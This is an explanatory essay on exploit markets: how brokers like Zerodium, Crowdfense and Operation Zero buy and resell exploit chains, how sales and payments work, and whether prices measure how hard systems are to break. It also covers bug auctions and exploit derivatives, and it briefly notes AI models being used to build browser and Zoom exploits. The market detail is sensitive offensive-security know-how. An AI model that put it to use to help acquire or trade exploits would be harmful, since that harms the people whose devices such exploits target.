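# Exploit prices as a measure of how hard hacking is

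## What is sold in exploit markets, and who buys it?

An exploit is working code that uses a flaw in software or hardware to make a system do something it should forbid, such as giving a stranger the messages on a phone. Researchers who write exploits can sell them. The buyers are mostly governments and their suppliers, and many deals go through exploit brokers, which are firms or individuals that buy from researchers and resell. Nearly all of this business is secret, but a few brokers have published lists of what they pay, and leaks and court cases have exposed some of the sales.

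Since AI models began to write exploits, exploit prices have mattered to people who would never buy one. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security firm XBOW took six days in 2026 to build an attack that joined three flaws in the Chrome browser and ran code on the underlying Windows computer. *AI Helps Researchers Uncover Zoom Zero-Click RCE in Less Than a Day* (Underhill, 2026) describes a comparable attack on the video-call program Zoom, which researchers found with public AI models in under 24 hours. Judging how much AI helped in either case requires a baseline, meaning what the attack would cost without AI. For example, the model helped enormously if a skilled team without AI would have needed half a year for the Chrome attack, but only a little if the team would have needed a week. The uplift is how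 far AI lowers the cost, or raises the chance of success, relative to the baseline.

Intelligence agencies build and buy exploits, so they know part of the baseline for how hard hacking is, but they keep it secret. Researchers who publish their work know another part. Market prices may be a third source, but using them requires knowing what is being sold. People in the trade also disagree about how AI is affecting the market. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026), a post for the security firm Margin Research, calls the market's future "one of the most hotly debated topics today".

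### Flaws, exploits and chains

Suppose an agency wants to read the messages on someone's phone. It sends the target a link to a page containing code that takes advantage of a mistake in how the phone's browser handles memory. The mistake is called a vulnerability, and the code is called an exploit. The exploit lets the agency run its own instructions on the phone, but only inside the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the phone. A second exploit breaks out of the sandbox and takes control of the operating system. If the spyware has to survive a restart, the agency needs another technique. Exploits combined in this way form an exploit chain. An attack is called zero-click if the target doesn't have to tap anything, for example because it starts with a message that the phone processes on arrival.

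A zero-day is a vulnerability that the phone's maker does not yet know about, and so has had zero days to fix. The term also covers exploits that rely on one. Once someone discloses the vulnerability, it becomes an n-day. A patch usually exists by then, but n-days still sell, at lower prices, because they work on unpatched devices.

A bug, a working exploit and a chain of exploits that someone maintains are different goods. The purchases of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, illustrate the difference between the first two. Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Hacking Team*, reconstructed them from the company's e-mail archive, which leaked in 2015. The company paid an Italian researcher, Rosario Valotta, €3,500 a month to run fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed input until it crashes. He found many crashes, but few looked exploitable. One crash in the Firefox browser looked promising,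 but after months of analysis Hacking Team still could not turn it into an exploit. The French firm Vupen exploited the same bug to win a prize at the hacking contest Pwn2Own in 2014.

Even a working exploit may not be good enough. In *Shaping the future 0-day market*, a slide deck for the broker Crowdfense, Zapparoli Manzoni says that of 100 submissions, about 30 reach testing, 15 are approved and no more than 5 are used against real targets. Crowdfense sells testing as part of its service, so it has a reason to make untested exploits look poor. Still, it is believable that many fall short, since an exploit that crashes the phone one time in five will alert the person it is meant to spy on.

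Exploits also stop working over time, because makers constantly update their products and an update can remove a flaw on purpose or by accident. According to Crowdfense, an exploit lasts on average a year or more in networking equipment, about nine months in desktop software and only three to six months in important classes of phone. At that rate, a customer who wants uninterrupted access to phones would need two to four exploits a year for each link in the chain that breaks.

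Sellers offer goods at every stage of this process. In *Selling 0-days to governments and offensive security companies*, Shwartz (2019) draws on his time as a broker to sort them into three levels. The highest is a complete chain of exploits, followed by a single exploit, such as one that gets in or one that takes over the operating system, and then a component, such as a method of getting round one particular defence. The term "an iPhone exploit" could refer to any of these.

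### The buyers

Brokers usually trade in single pieces. A broker may sell a piece to a government, a company or another broker, who resells it, according to *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank that drew on interviews with people in the business.

Four brokers matter most for the public record of prices. Vupen, which opened in Montpellier in 2004, sold exploits to police and intelligence agencies, and the US National Security Agency subscribed to its service. Vupen was unusually public about its work. After it broke into Chrome at Pwn2Own in 2012, its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, refused to tell Google how. The digital-rights group EFF quoted him as saying, "We wouldn't share this with Google for even $1 million." Vupen closed in 2015, and within months its founders launched Zerodium in the United States. Zerodium bought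 exploits from independent researchers and was the first broker to publish a full price chart. In January 2025, it replaced its website with a single page containing an encryption key.

Crowdfense, from the United Arab Emirates, started its public programme to buy exploits in 2018 with a budget of $10 million and later raised it to $30 million, as SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* reported. In 2026 it was also supplying a feed of n-day exploits to NDAY Security, a firm that tests its clients' defences. Crowdfense has confusingly called its programme a "bug bounty". A bug bounty usually pays for a flaw so that the maker can fix it, but Crowdfense's customers want the flaw to stay open.

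Matrix LLC, the company of a Russian named Sergey Zelenyuk, trades as Operation Zero and has offered rewards for exploits against American software. The US Treasury sanctioned him and the company in February 2026. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026) connected the sanctions to the case of Peter Williams, a former employee of Trenchant, the exploit-making arm of the defence contractor L3Harris. Williams had pleaded guilty to selling a Russian broker at least eight of his employer's tools, which were meant only for the US government and selected allies. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

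Google's *Buying Spying* distinguishes spyware vendors from brokers because vendors sell surveillance as a finished product. The customer gets a system for choosing a target and reading the results, with the exploits built in. The best-known vendor is NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus. Vendors find some exploits themselves and buy others, though some have trouble buying them. Hacking Team was short of exploits for years because many suppliers would deal only with governments, while competitors such as NSO advertised their zero-days to the same customers. Vendors also sell through resellers, who add another layer between the price and the product. Roberts and colleagues mention ten resellers that helped sell Pegasus to government buyers, and Mexican intermediaries who wrote contracts vague enough to hide both the product and its maker.

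Some governments skip the vendor and buy exploits for their own specialists to use. This was already happening on some scale in 2012, when Schneier warned in *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security* that governments and their suppliers were buying flaws to keep them secret. The same year, a Bangkok-based broker known as the Grugq said that 80% of his revenue came from the United States, as Greenberg reported in *Shopping For Zero-Days* (2012). The Hacking Team e-mails mention one of the company's contractors whose job in the Singaporean army was to test and repair the zero-days the army bought.

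Defenders also buy flaws. Software makers run bug bounties for their own products, and the Zero Day Initiative, which the security company TippingPoint started in 2005 and Trend Micro now runs, buys flaws in almost any company's products. According to the Zero Day Initiative's *FAQs*, it passes each flaw to the maker, normally allows 120 days for a patch, and never resells a flaw or uses it to attack. In the meantime, Trend Micro's customers get filters that block the attack without revealing the flaw. The initiative also requires less from researchers than brokers do, because it accepts a detailed description without a working exploit. A defender's payment and a broker's payment for the same flaw therefore often cover quite different amounts of work.

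The two sides compete for the same people, though. Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, had reported dozens of bugs to the Zero Day Initiative and a similar programme since 2011. His reports dropped steeply towards the end of 2013, when he began selling to Hacking Team.

### How a sale works

Exploits are awkward to sell because a buyer who examines one closely enough to be sure it works also learns the flaw, and could rebuild the exploit without paying. Buying without that check means relying on the seller's word. Hacking Team seems to have bought a fake Microsoft Office exploit this way from a firm called LEO Impact Security.

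The seller cannot solve the problem by describing the goods in more detail, because the description itself can reveal the flaw. When Hacking Team's archive exposed the catalogue of an American broker, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, Tsyrklevich judged some entries specific enough for an outsider to look for the bug. Most of the procedure in an exploit sale is meant to manage this risk to both sides.

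Shwartz, who spent about four years as a broker, described how a sale usually goes. The researcher or broker tells a potential client what the exploit does, but not how. They negotiate and sign a contract before the client receives any code. The contract binds both sides to confidentiality and specifies which versions of the product the exploit works on, which defences it defeats, how often it succeeds and how many seconds it takes, all to within about 5%. The parties use this specification to settle later disputes. Hacking Team, for example, agreed to buy an Adobe Reader exploit through the American broker Netragard, then found in testing that it failed on Windows 8.1. It was reminded that no one had promised support for that version, and the developer offered to add it for another $30,000.

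The client then tests the exploit, usually for 14 days and at most for 21, and may reject it if it doesn't meet its specification. The seller carries most of the risk during testing, because the client has the code and has paid nothing. Shwartz advised sellers to insist on access to the client's test environment. When Hacking Team first bought from Toropov, it offered to fly him to Milan to watch the testing, but he trusted the company and let it test alone for three days.

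Exclusivity, the promise that no one else will get the exploit, is valuable because every additional user raises the chance that somebody notices an attack and the maker issues a patch. Toropov charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale as for a non-exclusive one, whereas Vulnerabilities Brokerage International gave a buyer only 20% off a Firefox exploit for accepting a non-exclusive sale. But the buyer has no way to check that the promise is kept. Shwartz warned researchers not to sell an "exclusive" exploit twice, because the buyers move in the same small circles and will find out. Participants in the Atlantic Council's interviews said that some brokers and resellers still sell exclusive exploits more than once.

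Buyers commonly pay in instalments, so that the seller shares the risk of a patch. Shwartz said that buyers usually pay sums under $100,000 in full after testing, and split larger ones. Netragard's contract with Hacking Team's American representative split sums above $40,000 into one payment of half and two of a quarter, and reduced the payments if a patch came before the last one. Other contracts require the seller to supply a substitute if a patch disables the exploit. When this happened to one of Toropov's exploits for the Flash media player within a month of its sale, he replaced it free of charge. Adapting an exploit to a new version of the product is separate work, and Shwartz told researchers to charge for it. The price in a contract may therefore include a kind of insurance, some months of maintenance, or neither.

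A broker who arranges a sale takes a commission. Shwartz added his to the researcher's price, charging companies 17% and governments 15%. The Grugq also took 15%, but out of the researcher's payment. An exploit priced at $100,000 would therefore cost a government $115,000 through Shwartz, while one sold for $100,000 through the Grugq would earn the researcher $85,000. Other brokers buy exploits outright and resell them to several clients, or charge a subscription, so there is no visible commission.

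Commissions also compound when an exploit passes through several brokers. People in the industry told Roberts and colleagues that each broker adds 10 to 15%, so three brokers would raise the final price of the same exploit by a third to a half. Roberts and colleagues could not tell how much of this markup is in the public price lists.

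## Why might a price show how hard a system is to break?

Customers have trouble telling a secure product from an insecure one. Stuart Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, thought this was why so few companies made secure products. People would pay for a firewall because they understood what it did for them, but they couldn't compare the security of two operating systems. Counting security features didn't help, since competitors copied each other's features. Advertising security could also backfire. When Oracle called its products "unbreakable", researchers reported new flaws in them. Schechter proposed using a market to measure security in money. The case for using exploit prices to measure how hard a system is to break is based largely on his argument.

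### Cost to break

Schechter defined a system's cost to break as "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability" in it. The expected cost includes failed attempts, so if each attempt costs $30,000 and one in ten succeeds, an exploit costs $300,000 on average. "Anyone" means that the figure is the cost for whichever attacker can do it most cheaply. If most teams would need $1 million to break a system but one gifted person can reliably do it for $50,000, the cost to break is $50,000. An attacker can also buy a finished exploit, so the cost to break may be lower than the production cost, which is the cost of making a new one.

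The idea comes from cryptography, where researchers rate a cipher by estimating what an adversary would have to spend to break it with the cheapest equipment and the best known methods. Schechter wrote that, by the same logic, a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief. He added in a footnote that this fails if the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

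A thief can often use the same software exploit on many victims. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, considered thieves who use a single vulnerability against many organisations that have installed the same product. An exploit that costs $200,000 and works on 1,000 victims costs $200 per victim, so a high cost to break doesn't make any particular user safe. Cost to break also covers only one of the four things that determine the risk to a system according to Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues (2005) in *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy*: the time and effort a successful attack takes. The other three are how many adversaries the system has, how much they want to attack it, and what they risk by attacking.

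### An upper bound and a lower bound

Nobody can observe the cost to break directly, but Schechter showed how a company could put limits on it, even for a competitor's product.

The upper limit on the cost to break a product is the price the company pays when someone accepts its reward offer for a working exploit. Schechter assumed that a criminal could have bought the same exploit from the same person at the same price. If so, the cost to break is at most that price, and probably lower. The seller must supply a working exploit because the price of a flaw alone would not include the work of exploiting it.

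A Windows exploit sold in 2005 illustrates the reasoning. Around the start of December, someone found a flaw in how Windows handled Windows Metafile images. By the middle of the month, two or three competing groups of Russian hackers seemed to be selling an exploit for $4,000, according to an analyst at the security company Kaspersky cited in Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006). Microsoft released a patch in early January, so for a few weeks the cost to break Windows was at most $4,000. The exploit could have cost much more to produce, because the groups sold copies to anyone with the money and no single buyer had to cover the whole cost.

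Setting a lower limit on the cost of breaking a product takes more work. The company offers a fixed reward for every distinct flaw in its product, then pays each valid claim and repairs each flaw until the reports stop. Anyone who expects to find a flaw for less than the reward has a reason to look, and anyone who finds one has a reason to report it rather than sell it to a criminal who offers less. Once the reports stop, Schechter argued, the company can claim that its product costs at least the reward to break. The company has to repair the reported flaws because an attacker who learned of one could use it without paying to find it.

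Schechter also considered a researcher who sells a flaw elsewhere for less than the reward. The buyer could then report it to the company and keep the difference, but only if the company accepts anonymous reports.

Suppose a firm pays $200,000 for a working exploit against a phone called Alpha. The maker of a rival phone, Beta, offers $300,000 for every exploit that anyone reports, and has fixed every flaw it knows of. Nobody claims the reward any more. The purchase proves that Alpha's cost to break was at most $200,000 on the day of the sale. The unclaimed reward shows, if Schechter's assumptions hold, that Beta's is at least $300,000. Writing C for cost to break:

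C(Alpha) ≤ $200,000 < $300,000 ≤ C(Beta)

Beta is therefore harder to break, although neither number is the actual cost of breaking either phone. Alpha might cost $20,000 to break, and Beta might cost $3 million. The comparison holds only until Alpha's maker fixes the flaw, because the next exploit may cost more.

Suppose an exploit for a phone sells for $200,000, and the phone's maker offers a $300,000 reward for breaking the same phone that nobody claims. If the maker repaired the flaw after the sale and before offering the reward, the two numbers are consistent, and the repairs have made the phone harder to break. But if the exploit still works while the reward goes unclaimed, its owner is turning down $300,000, perhaps because they expect to earn more by using it or don't trust the maker to pay. In that case, the unclaimed reward is not a lower bound on the cost of breaking the phone.

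### When an unclaimed reward misleads

RSA, a security company, made one of the earliest attempts to measure cost to break with a prize. It offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break the keys used by its encryption system. Schechter thought the prize might have helped the system become an industry standard. A cipher is well suited to this test because the puzzle stays the same and anyone can check a solution. Software is harder to test this way. eWeek's *Hacker Challenges Are an Extremely Poor Testing Technique* criticised contests in which a vendor invites the public to attack a test system and declares the product unbeaten if no one succeeds. The vendor pays for almost none of the labour, so few skilled people may have bothered to try.

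Ozment (2007) argued in *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis, that a high permanent reward attracts more people to search for flaws, so a price that stays high is a reliable indicator of how hard a system is to break. But he warned that a new type of flaw, or a new tool for finding flaws, can quickly make the estimate obsolete. AI models that find flaws are such tools, so a reward that went unclaimed for years before they existed is weak evidence of what it costs to break the system now.

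Researchers also consider their chances of being paid. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) notes that an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, because it also reflects risk and the trouble of making a claim. Suppose an exploit costs $200,000 to develop and the reward is $300,000, but researchers expect the product's maker to reject half of all valid reports as duplicates. The expected payment is $150,000, so nobody tries, and the reward goes unclaimed even though it is $100,000 above the cost to break.

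The reward also has to exceed what criminals would pay. *Bug Auctions* accepts that a maker won't hear about flaws that would sell for more on the black market, or that the finder would rather use than report. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017), a study of a Russian cybercrime market, found exploits on sale for $150 to $8,000, as much as or more than legitimate programmes paid. That market served criminals who infect computers in bulk, so its prices don't show what a government would pay for a zero-day.

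Finally, the reports have to stop at some point. If a product has so many flaws that fixing one doesn't change the chance of finding another, the company could keep paying indefinitely without establishing a lower bound. In his thesis, Ozment compiled eight years of vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD and found signs that people were finding them at a declining rate. But OpenBSD's developers care more than most about security, and a product that gains new code every month may never run short of flaws.

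### Why a broker's offer supplies neither bound

Suppose a broker advertises up to $2 million for an exploit chain against a phone. The offer alone doesn't show that the phone costs about $2 million to break, or even establish a limit on that cost.

A price is an upper bound on the cost to break a system only if someone has sold at that price, and brokers do not say which of their offers researchers have accepted. Any sale may have been for well below the advertised maximum, and if nobody sold, the cost to break could be $5 million. Even a confirmed sale price would be an upper bound only for buyers the seller would accept, so it would show less than Schechter assumed. A researcher who sells to a government's supplier might refuse to sell to a criminal, just as many suppliers refused to deal with Hacking Team.

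The offer doesn't supply a lower bound either, because the broker's customers want the flaw to stay open. After a purchase, the phone is as easy to break into as before, and a working exploit for it is in circulation. A broker may also turn down exploits because its customers have enough, whereas Schechter's company must keep buying until nobody has anything left to report.

Even an offer known to have gone unclaimed is not a reliable lower bound on the cost of breaking a system, because some of the people who could claim it won't deal with brokers. Computerwoche, a German trade magazine, described the view among some researchers that they should report flaws to the maker for free and publish the details once a patch is out. Such researchers might be able to break the phone for $100,000 and would still ignore the $2 million. Other hackers refuse makers' rewards. Vupen had ruled out sharing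 its exploit with Google even for $1 million, so an unclaimed reward of that size would not have shown that Chrome was safe from Vupen.

The amount of an offer also depends on how badly customers want the exploit, so two equally difficult targets can attract very different offers.

### Rewards that rise until someone claims them

A fixed reward is an expensive way to find the cost to break, because a company that sets it too high overpays for every easy flaw. Schechter proposed starting low and raising the reward until someone claims it. Suppose Ana could find a flaw for $40,000 and Ben could find it for $70,000. Ana won't look for it while the reward is below $40,000. She would like to wait until the reward reaches $100,000, but once it passes $70,000, Ben has a reason to find the flaw and claim the money first. The company will probably pay between $40,000 and $70,000, which is a fair estimate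 of how hard the flaw is to find.

After each claim, the reward returns to its starting level and rises again. As testers find the easy flaws, the reward should climb higher before anyone claims it, so the record of payments would show how the product's security changed over time.

Ozment recognised this as an auction with one buyer and many sellers, in which the price rises until a seller accepts, and called it a bug auction. In his worked example, a company starts the reward at $100 before releasing its product and, judging by his sums, raises it by $1 an hour. After two months of repairs, testers go 14 days without finding a flaw, and the reward reaches $436. The company then releases the product and restarts the reward at $250. Customers quickly find four flaws. Then nobody finds another for 32 days, and the company advertises an unclaimed reward of $1,018.

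Both sides could cheat. Testers might agree to hold back their reports until the reward was high, which would make the product look more secure than it was. An employee might plant a flaw for a friend to report, making the product look worse. A tester could also report a flaw and then sell it to criminals, who could use it until the patch came out. To discourage this, Ozment suggested withholding part of the payment if attacks appeared before the patch. But then a company could save money by leaking the exploit itself. If the reward grew too large, the company could also bring it down by having an accomplice claim it with a planted flaw. Ozment wanted a trusted third party to check the reports and hold the money, and he thought companies would mostly avoid cheating for fear of damaging their reputations.

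The cost may be a bigger obstacle than the cheating. Ozment estimated the budget as *rt* + *vR₀*, where *r* is the rate at which the reward rises, *t* is how long the auction lasts, *v* is the number of flaws claimed and *R₀* is the starting reward. The increases add up to at most *rt* because the reward resets after every claim. For example, a reward that starts at $100,000 and rises by $1,000 a day for two years would cost up to $3.73 million if testers found 30 flaws. That is much less than the $9 million it would cost to pay a fixed $300,000 per flaw, but it is still a lot to pay for a measurement. The company would also pay for reports that some researchers used to send for free. And every repair would be public, so customers who judge a product by its number of patches might conclude that the most carefully tested product was the least secure.

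In July 2007, the Swiss firm WabiSabiLabi opened something like a bug auction, a website for selling undisclosed flaws. Anderson and Moore's *Information Security Economics* described it as an implementation of Ozment's idea. Approved buyers bid for individual flaws, as on eBay, but no maker had promised to buy and repair them all, and without that promise the prices did not provide a lower bound.

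The site struggled even to sell flaws. Network Computing's *WSLabi Woos Microsoft* reported that the site had sold eight so far, for between a few hundred and 5,000 euros, and that at one point none of the 15 flaws on offer had bids. Researchers eventually submitted more than 150, but Roberto Preatoni, the firm's director of strategy, said in Dark Reading's *Online Auction for Vulnerabilities Mulls Shutdown* that there were "very little buyers". The firm did not publish its sales data, so outsiders could not have used its prices as a measure. It also faced the old problem of describing a flaw to buyers without revealing it. According to eWeek, the listing for a flaw in a plug-in for the mail program SquirrelMail gave researchers enough information to find the flaw.

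### Betting on whether a flaw will appear

Rainer Böhme, another researcher in the economics of security, wanted a price that anyone could look up. In *Vulnerability markets*, the summary of his talk to a German hacker congress in December 2005, he wrote that the market for vulnerabilities was "neither structured nor liquid". He asked the audience to imagine a financial firm quoting a daily "kernel hardness index", the kernel being the core of an operating system.

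Böhme compared several ways of organising such a market, including prizes, bug auctions and companies such as iDefense and TippingPoint, which bought flaws to warn their subscribers. By his account, a year's subscription cost more than ten times what the companies paid for a flaw. Their prices might have been a good source of data, but Anderson and Moore pointed out in *The Economics of Information Security* that the companies did not publish them. Böhme also considered insurance against hacking, since an insurer that expects more break-ins will charge more. He thought it was promising but expensive to arrange. Insurers also struggle because one flaw can hit many of their customers at once. He preferred exploit derivatives as a timely indicator, though he presented the comparison as a starting point for discussion.

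An exploit derivative is a contract that pays out depending on whether someone finds a flaw by a certain date. Anderson and Moore explain that an exchange could issue the contracts in pairs. One might pay $100 if somebody reports a serious flaw in a program by the end of the year, and the other might pay $100 if nobody does. Exactly one of them will pay, so together they are worth about $100. If the first trades at $10, traders put the chance of such a report at roughly 10%.

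A security researcher who blogs as sirdarckcat revived the idea in 2016 and explained how trading would improve the estimate. In the researcher's example, Mallory studies a plug-in and charges $10 for a promise to pay $100 if a bug turns up within a year. Eve has examined the plug-in more thoroughly and offers the same bet for $5. Mallory can buy Eve's bet and make $5 whether or not a bug turns up, since Eve would cover any payout. Trades like this would push the price towards the estimate of whoever knew the program best and was willing to bet on it.

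The price would reflect the probability that someone reports a flaw, rather than the cost of finding one. An obscure program might be easy to break but have a low chance of a reported flaw because nobody is looking. But the market could also reward discovery, since someone who finds a flaw can buy contracts that pay if one is reported, and then publish it. If each contract cost $10 and paid $100, 4,000 contracts would cost $40,000 and pay $400,000, for a profit of $360,000. If traders were always willing to sell that many at that price and still nobody published a flaw, Schechter's reasoning would suggest that breaking the program costs around $360,000 or more. In a small market, the researcher's own purchases would raise the price long before the 4,000th contract.

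Traders could manipulate the market by spreading rumours of a flaw, breaking into a list of forthcoming security advisories, or contributing flawed code and betting on its discovery. A maker could use legal threats to stop researchers from publishing. Somebody would also have to decide what counted as a serious flaw, and traders might try to bribe that person. To address this last problem, Böhme proposed making the conditions as clear as possible. For instance, the exchange could set up a standard computer containing a secret file and pay out if anyone read it.

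Two projects, BeeWise and Consensus Point, experimented briefly with exploit derivatives in 2011. sirdarckcat thought the idea came too early in 2006, when the industry had little experience of vulnerability markets. He thought running a prediction market was still too complicated and expensive in 2011, and hoped cryptocurrency would make it cheaper.

Rao, Link and colleagues (2018), in *A Trading Market to Incentivize Secure Software*, later built a prototype of a related market and tested it in simulation. In their main example, a user called Adam stakes $160 that a bug will still be there in two weeks, and a developer called Beth stakes $40 that it won't. Adam hopes to lose, because Beth would then have fixed the bug and earned his $160 as payment. A user could make a similar offer to pay for finding a vulnerability. This might be a good way to fund security work, but it would make the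 price a poor forecast. The stakes imply an 80% chance that the bug will survive, but Adam's stake reflects what he will pay to have it fixed. Rao and colleagues expected only a few people to trade each contract, so there would be no crowd to correct the price.

Exploit derivatives would also miss much of the trade that brokers handle, because they pay out only when a flaw becomes public. A government could buy an exploit and use it secretly for a year without triggering a payout. The price would move only if someone who knew about the exploit placed a bet.

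## What do the published price lists say, and how have they changed?

In 2012, the highest publicly known price for a phone exploit was $250,000, the top of a range that a journalist collected for iPhone exploits. In 2025, a new company offered up to $20 million for a way to hack any smartphone with a text message. Prices rose over those years, but the eightyfold difference doesn't measure the increase, because the two figures come from different sources and describe different products.

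In the price lists, remote code execution means running the attacker's code on a device from a distance, and local privilege escalation means turning limited access to the device into control of its operating system. A full chain contains every exploit needed for complete control, and a chain with persistence keeps that control after a restart. A one-click attack requires the victim to tap something, usually a link, so brokers pay less for it than for a zero-click attack.

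### From the Forbes chart to Zerodium's lists

The first widely read price list was a chart in the March 2012 Forbes article in which Greenberg described the Grugq's business. iPhone exploits were the most expensive, at $100,000 to $250,000. Exploits for Windows cost $60,000 to $120,000, those for Android $30,000 to $60,000, and those for Adobe Reader $5,000 to $30,000. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) still used these four ranges ten years later. The prices assumed that the exploit worked on the newest version of the product, that the buyer got it exclusively, and that nobody told the maker. By comparison, Greenberg wrote that the Zero Day Initiative would pay at most about $10,000 for a new way of breaking into an iPhone.

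The chart came from unnamed sources, and some readers didn't believe it. In *Buying Exploits on the Grey Market*, the security writer Schneier (2012) said he didn't trust the story, but he later wrote that the price list was true. On the Hack in the Box news site, l33tdawg (2012) complained in *Forbes says iOS exploits being sold for $250,000* that the article was full of "fear, uncertainty and doubt".

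Zerodium published its first list in November 2015. The list came from a buyer, unlike the Forbes chart. eWeek reported that the lowest price was up to $5,000, for flaws in common web applications. A full chain for Android was worth up to $100,000, and the top price was $500,000 for a remote jailbreak, which takes full control of an iPhone from a distance. In the same month, Zerodium said it was paying $1 million under a temporary promotion for a chain against iOS 9, then the iPhone's operating system. That was twice the list price for much the same thing. Zerodium's founder, Bekrar, had told eWeek in September that the company was spending $400,000 to $600,000 a month on vulnerabilities, so a single iPhone chain at the list price could have used up a month's budget.

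The hosts of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever compared Zerodium's chart to a "rack rate", the full price a hotel quotes before discounts.

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an online compilation, covers the later history. Zerodium raised its iPhone price to $1.5 million in September 2016 and added messaging apps at $500,000 in August 2017. In January 2019, it offered $2 million for a zero-click iPhone jailbreak, $1 million for an exploit against WhatsApp or Apple's iMessage, and $500,000 for one against Chrome. The compilation has some mistakes. It records the iPhone's rise to $1.5 million twice, a year apart. It also includes a $2 million zero-click Android exploit in the January 2019 list, which conflicts with journalists' reports of Zerodium's price changes that September.

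### Android overtakes the iPhone

On 3 September 2019, Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a zero-click Android full chain with persistence. It offered $2 million for the equivalent iPhone exploit (9to5Mac, 2019), so Android topped the list for the first time. The change came days after Google researchers revealed that attackers had been hacking iPhones through malicious websites.

Zerodium's prices moved in several directions, though many headlines reported the change as Android exploits now being worth more than iPhone exploits. The Android chain was a new entry, according to PortSwigger's *Zerodium revamps exploit bounty payouts*, so it had no earlier price to compare with. The zero-click iPhone price didn't change, but Zerodium cut its price for a one-click iPhone chain from $1.5 million to $1 million. It also halved the price of a one-click iMessage exploit to $500,000 and raised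 the zero-click version from $1 million to $1.5 million, as iTnews' *Android exploits now pay more than iOS ones* reported. Security Affairs reported the same 50% rise for WhatsApp.

Zerodium had paid $1 million for an iMessage attack whether or not the target had to tap something. It then raised the price to $1.5 million for attacks that needed no tap and cut it to $500,000 for attacks that did. The average of the two prices stayed at $1 million, so it doesn't show the change.

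Bekrar said the market was "flooded" with iPhone exploits and that Zerodium had started refusing some. Zapparoli Manzoni, the director of Crowdfense, also told Vice that more iPhone chains were for sale, but said that not all of them were "intelligence-grade". CERT-EU (2019), the computer-security team of the European Union's institutions, thought the Android price was high probably because Android had become more secure.

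In May 2020, Zerodium announced on Twitter that it had received too many submissions and would stop buying new iPhone privilege escalations, remote code execution exploits for Apple's Safari browser, and sandbox escapes for the next two to three months. It also expected prices for one-click iPhone chains without persistence to fall.

Price lists don't show how many exploits the broker still wants to buy. A researcher who finished a Safari exploit in June 2020 could have found a price for it on an old copy of Zerodium's chart, but Zerodium would have paid nothing for it. Anyone who reconstructs the price history from saved copies of the chart could therefore miss the period when demand for these exploits was weakest.

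### Crowdfense and the $20 million offers

*New zero-day startup offers $20 million for tools* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025) dates Crowdfense's start to 2018, when it offered up to $3 million for exploits targeting the iPhone, Android, Windows and macOS. Apple World Today's *Crowddfense offering up to $3 million for a zero-day exploit* called this the highest public price for such tools.

In 2019, Crowdfense raised its total budget to $15 million and kept the same maximum price, which now applied to a zero-click full chain with persistence against iPhones or Android phones. It offered up to $1.5 million for a Chrome exploit on Windows and up to $500,000 for a Safari exploit on a Mac. Its 2024 prices were much higher. SC Media reported $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits, up to $5 million for Android, $3 million to $5 million for iMessage or WhatsApp, up to $3.5 million for Safari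 and up to $3 million for Chrome. The highest price was $9 million for a zero-click chain delivered by text message, so the total budget of $30 million would buy three exploits at that price.

Crowdfense's list doesn't seem to have changed since 2024. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (May 2026) still used the 2024 prices, and there is no known public record of a newer list from later in 2026.

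Operation Zero made its best-known offer in September 2023. Paganini (2023), in *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*, quoted the announcement, which offered "From $200,000 up to $20,000,000" for iPhone exploits and the same for Android. The range covered everything from a single component, such as a sandbox escape, to a full chain. Because the announcement also said that payouts were increasing, the range is easy to misread as a rise from $200,000 to $20 million. *Confirmed Historical Prices* lists $200,000 as the company's earlier maximum, possibly because of this misreading. If so, the hundredfold increase it implies is the difference in price between the cheapest and most expensive products in one offer.

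The maximum was still far above its competitors' maximums, which SecurityWeek reported as $2.5 million at Zerodium and $3 million at Crowdfense. Operation Zero's chief executive, Zelenyuk, replied that both rivals were probably paying more than the prices on their old public lists. Some evidence supports this. *A WhatsApp zero-day exploit can cost several million dollars* (Paganini, 2023) describes leaked documents from 2021 with a price of $1.7 million to $8 million for a zero-click exploit against WhatsApp on Android, compared with Zerodium's public price of $1.5 million.

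CPO Magazine wrote that the simplest explanation for the $20 million offer was that Operation Zero didn't intend to pay anywhere near that much. According to Cyber Security News, Zelenyuk told reporters that the prices might be temporary. In March 2025, the company advertised up to $4 million for a full chain that started from the messaging app Telegram. *Confirmed Historical Prices* reports that Zelenyuk cut the $20 million offer to $2.5 million in August 2025. This is unconfirmed, and Franceschi-Bicchierai still wrote that month that Operation Zero had offered $20 million.

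Advanced Security Solutions, a new company in the United Arab Emirates, offered up to $20 million for tools that could hack any smartphone with a text message. The closest product on Crowdfense's list had a maximum of $9 million a year earlier. *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (Red Hot Cyber, 2025) reports that the company offered up to $15 million for other exploits, but only $2 million for one against WhatsApp, Signal or Telegram. Crowdfense's maximum for WhatsApp was $5 million, so the new company was offering more than twice as much as Crowdfense for the text-message tools but less than half as much for a WhatsApp exploit.

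A advertised price deserves little weight if the buyer has no record of purchases, because advertising a high price costs almost nothing and can bring a new firm publicity and a look at what researchers have to sell. Krebs on Security's *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup* (2026) investigated IRIS C2, a company whose website advertised possible million-dollar payouts for exploits. Two convicted felons ran the company, and their recent ventures included fake intelligence companies.

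| Date | Publisher | Product | Advertised price |
|---|---|---|---|
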